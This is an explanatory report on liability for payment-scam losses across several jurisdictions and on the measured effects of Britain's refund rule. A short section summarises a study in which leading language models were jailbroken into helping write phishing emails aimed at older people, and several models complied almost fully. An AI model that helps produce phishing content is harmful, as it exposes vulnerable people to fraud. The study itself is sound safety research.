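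A company that skips a verification check may have to bear the loss itself, even if it has insurance. Some crime and cyber policies cover a payment sent on fraudulent instructions only if an employee first verified them, for example by calling a number already on file. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an insurer's refusal to pay Star Title Partners, a Florida company that had wired a mortgage payoff to a fraudster, partly because the company had not followed its own procedures for verifying the instructions, as the policy required. The court also found that the fraudster had not posed as one of the kinds of people the policy listed.

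Insurance that pays only if staff verified the request by callback can exclude most of the losses a company expects it to cover. Suppose clerks receive 100 convincing requests from fake suppliers, skip the callback on 20 and lose the money each time. If the criminal controls the number in only 1 of every 1,000 callbacks, the other 80 requests lead to an average of 0.08 losses. The policy would then exclude more than 99 percent of the losses. Insurers can reply that the condition gives managers a strong reason to enforce callbacks, and that this is worth more than the payout. A company that accepts such a policy needs a record of who called, when and on what number, and should not count on the insurance to cover a clerk's lapse.

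### People with the least room for error

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested whether attackers could get six leading language models to help with phishing, and several models complied almost completely with certain kinds of request. In a second test, AI-written phishing emails compromised 11 percent of 108 older volunteers. Because that is about 12 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 18 percent.

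The result shows that such emails work on some older people, but not that older people are easier to fool than younger people. Testing that would require sending the same emails to younger volunteers.

Age groups differ more clearly in how much a mistake costs them. People over 60 account for a larger share of the losses reported to the FBI than of the complaints, probably in part because they have more savings to lose. Retired people also have fewer working years left to replace those savings.

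Some people can't follow the standard advice. A deaf person may not be able to make an ordinary voice callback, and someone with dementia may not remember a safe word or why the family chose it. A blind person can't see a scam label on a phone screen.

People with limited English may also find it harder to notice odd wording in an English message, or to search for a company's real number on an English website. Until recently, their own language gave them some protection because few foreign criminals could write it well. Heiding and Lermen point out that language models help attackers overcome language barriers, so a fluent message in someone's first language no longer suggests that the sender belongs to their community.

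Compensation rules that assume an average customer can make these disadvantages worse by treating a failure to heed a warning as carelessness. Under Britain's rules, a bank can't refuse a refund for lack of care if a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves, but the bank has to recognize the vulnerability. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that some British firms identified a vulnerable customer in 2 percent of claims and others in 38 percent. Differences among customers could explain part of that gap, but probably not all.

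### Who pressed "send"

Many legal systems treat a payment differently depending on whether the customer authorized it. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, limits customers' liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it. Herley noted that negligence doesn't raise this limit, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is still unauthorized if a criminal makes it with a card or code obtained by fraud. If the customer makes the transfer, the regulation generally gives them no right to a refund, no matter how elaborate the lie. A customer who reads out a code, which banks constantly warn against, therefore has a strong claim when the criminal empties the account, while one who follows a caller's instruction to move the money to a "safe account" usually has none. Deborah Del Mastro and her husband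 sent the payments themselves, so the rule on unauthorized transfers does not help them.

Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, the bank pays for a phishing loss if it failed a listed duty, such as alerting the customer to transactions in real time. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed one of its own, such as filtering texts with malicious links, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

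The framework covers cases where criminals use credentials that a customer entered on a fake website or app. It excludes customers who read their details to a caller and those who make the payment themselves. A customer persuaded to give a code to an automated caller is therefore not covered, although the harm is the same as on a fake website.

The European Union has agreed on broader rules that are not yet law. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026), but the European Parliament still has to vote. The rules would apply about 21 months after official publication (Ecovis, *RegRally Insights*, 2026), so they are unlikely to help anyone before about September 2028.

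Under the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), a payment that a criminal makes with fraudulently obtained credentials does not count as authorized. The bank must refund it by the end of the next business day unless it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The bank must supply the evidence, and a correct login is not necessarily enough. It must also ask the customer what happened before concluding that they were at fault.

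Gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN in plain view next to the card. The text suggests weighing how new and complex the fraud was, whether the customer had fallen for the same kind before, what might make them more vulnerable, and whether the bank gave clear, specific warnings. For now, the novelty of voice cloning could help a customer who was deceived by it. As cloning becomes familiar and banks issue specific warnings about it, the same factors could count against later victims.

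The new rules also cover some payments that customers make themselves. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank must refund the full amount if a scammer posed as a bank employee and the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. In 2024 Parliament wanted to include impersonation of any other public or private body, as Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024) records. The agreed rule does not cover scammers who pose as tax officials, suppliers or relatives. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate banks for refunds.

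Australia is also making companies outside banking responsible. The national audit office (ANAO) cites losses of at least A$2.03 billion from 494,732 reported scams in 2024. Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025, and the Australian Treasury (2026) announced on May 28 that the government had designated banks, telecommunications companies and key digital platforms as the first sectors. According to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, the financial regulator, most duties begin on March 31, 2027, and the government is still developing the detailed codes.

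The Australian framework gives victims no general right to a refund. Gilbert + Tobin (2026), a law firm, describes penalties of up to A$50 million per breach and a right for victims to sue for damages. The draft rules would also provide for refunds of verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports that, even before the framework takes effect, ASIC has secured an A$35 million court penalty from a retail bank for failings in scam prevention.

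| Place | Status in December 2026 | Customer pays a fake bank employee | Parent pays a fake child |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In force | Usually no right to a refund | Usually no right to a refund |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | Outside the framework | Outside the framework |
| European Union | Agreed, not yet law | Full refund after reports to police and bank | Outside the impersonation rule |
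| Britain | In force since October 2024 | Refund up to £85,000, unless too careless | Refund up to £85,000, unless too careless |
| Australia | Most duties start March 31, 2027 | Compensation if a company failed in its duties | Compensation if a company failed in its duties |

### What happened when British banks had to pay

Britain has gone furthest in making payment firms cover scam losses, and it has the best evidence on the effects. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers who lose money in authorized payment scams, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm can deduct up to £100 per claim and refuse claims from customers who didn't take enough care. The rule covers domestic bank transfers but not international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a customer's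 own accounts.

Frontier Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the policy's first year for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). It estimates that scam losses, dated by when each scam happened, were 21 percent lower than in 2023, or £73 million a year. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54 to 65 percent. The PSR (2026) reports a refund rate of 88 percent, or £316 million over 18 months, but counts only claims that firms judged eligible. The 65 percent also includes most of the losses that the rule excludes.

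The total amount banks refunded hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller sum, but they spent more on prevention, claims handling and reporting.

| Annual effect of the British policy | Frontier Economics' estimate |
|---|---|
| Reduction in scam losses | £73m |
| Extra costs for banks and other payment firms | £44m to £56m |
| Net benefit | £17m to £29m |
| Net benefit including scams not yet reported and the rise in international scams | −£4m to £8m |

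The last row assumes that the policy caused the entire rise in international scams, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Criminals may have switched to international scams because the refund rule doesn't cover them, but the evaluation can't show how many did. Frontier Economics still thinks the net benefit is probably positive, since fraud would otherwise have grown.

Every British firm came under the rule at once, so there is no comparison group. The consultants' evidence is partly that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money for their size cut their rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent. Some of this would have happened anyway, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next. But the falls were large, and interviews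 support the consultants' explanation. One firm said its new liability led it to carry out a review under its chief executive, introduce new detection models and hold risky payments. Its losses were about half of what it had forecast.

The results fit Calabresi's argument. Before the policy, some firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as others, relative to their total payments, and generally paid nothing toward refunds for it. Customers who sent that money could not have known which firms criminals preferred. The banks' extra spending is also modest on Herley's scale. If people's time is valued at £10 an hour, £50 million equals six minutes a year for each of 50 million adults.

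Refunds still depend heavily on where the customer banks. Firms that had joined an earlier voluntary refund scheme returned 48 to 94 percent of losses, while other firms returned 21 to 45 percent. Differences in record-keeping and in the types of scam explain some of the gap. The policy excludes cryptocurrency exchanges, which matters most to victims of investment scams because scammers often direct them there. Losses through these exchanges rose from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, though they were already growing before the policy.

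### What customers can still reasonably be expected to do

The best argument for leaving some responsibility with customers is that only they know the context. A bank sees a payment's amount, recipient and time, but doesn't know that the supplier has never changed accounts before or that the customer's daughter is supposed to be at work. A bank that had to refund everything might also question or block more honest payments. Frontier Economics found more friction in Britain, mainly for riskier payments, but little evidence of serious harm to customers or businesses.

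Critics also argue that refunds make people careless. The PSR found no sign that people had become significantly less cautious, based on firms rejecting only 3 percent of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months. This low rate is weaker evidence than it seems, since firms told Frontier Economics that the caution standard is hard to apply even when they doubt the customer took enough care. One firm rejected over a quarter of its claims for this reason and others rejected none, so the rate reflects firms' policies as well as customers' behavior.

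A better reason to doubt the effect is that only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey were aware of the rule, and people won't become less careful because of a protection they don't know about. That could change as awareness grows. Even then, a refund doesn't undo all the harm, since 85 percent of surveyed victims reported long-term effects such as distress or loss of trust.

False claims are another risk, because a customer could send money to a friend and report a scam. British firms rejected 0.5 percent of claims by value for this reason. The true share is probably higher, because some firms suspect false claims they can't prove. Still, false claims would have to be many times more common than those confirmed to outweigh the £39 million a year that honest victims gained from higher refund rates.

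Banks have a strong point that they can't see a deception that happens on a social network or a phone line. That is a reason for social networks and phone companies to share the cost, which Britain's rule doesn't require. Several of the consultants' interviewees objected that the rule puts the incentives mainly on payment firms, although much of the fraud starts elsewhere. The regulator, the PSR, said in its response to the evaluation that technology and telecommunications companies must play their part. It plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach their victims.

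When several companies share responsibility for a scam, a victim who met the scammer on a social network, talked by phone and paid through a bank may not know which company failed. Australia will send all such complaints to one body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, so that victims don't have to pursue each company separately. Victims may still have to wait while the companies dispute who was at fault, whereas in Britain the customer's own bank must pay first and recover half from the receiving firm afterward.
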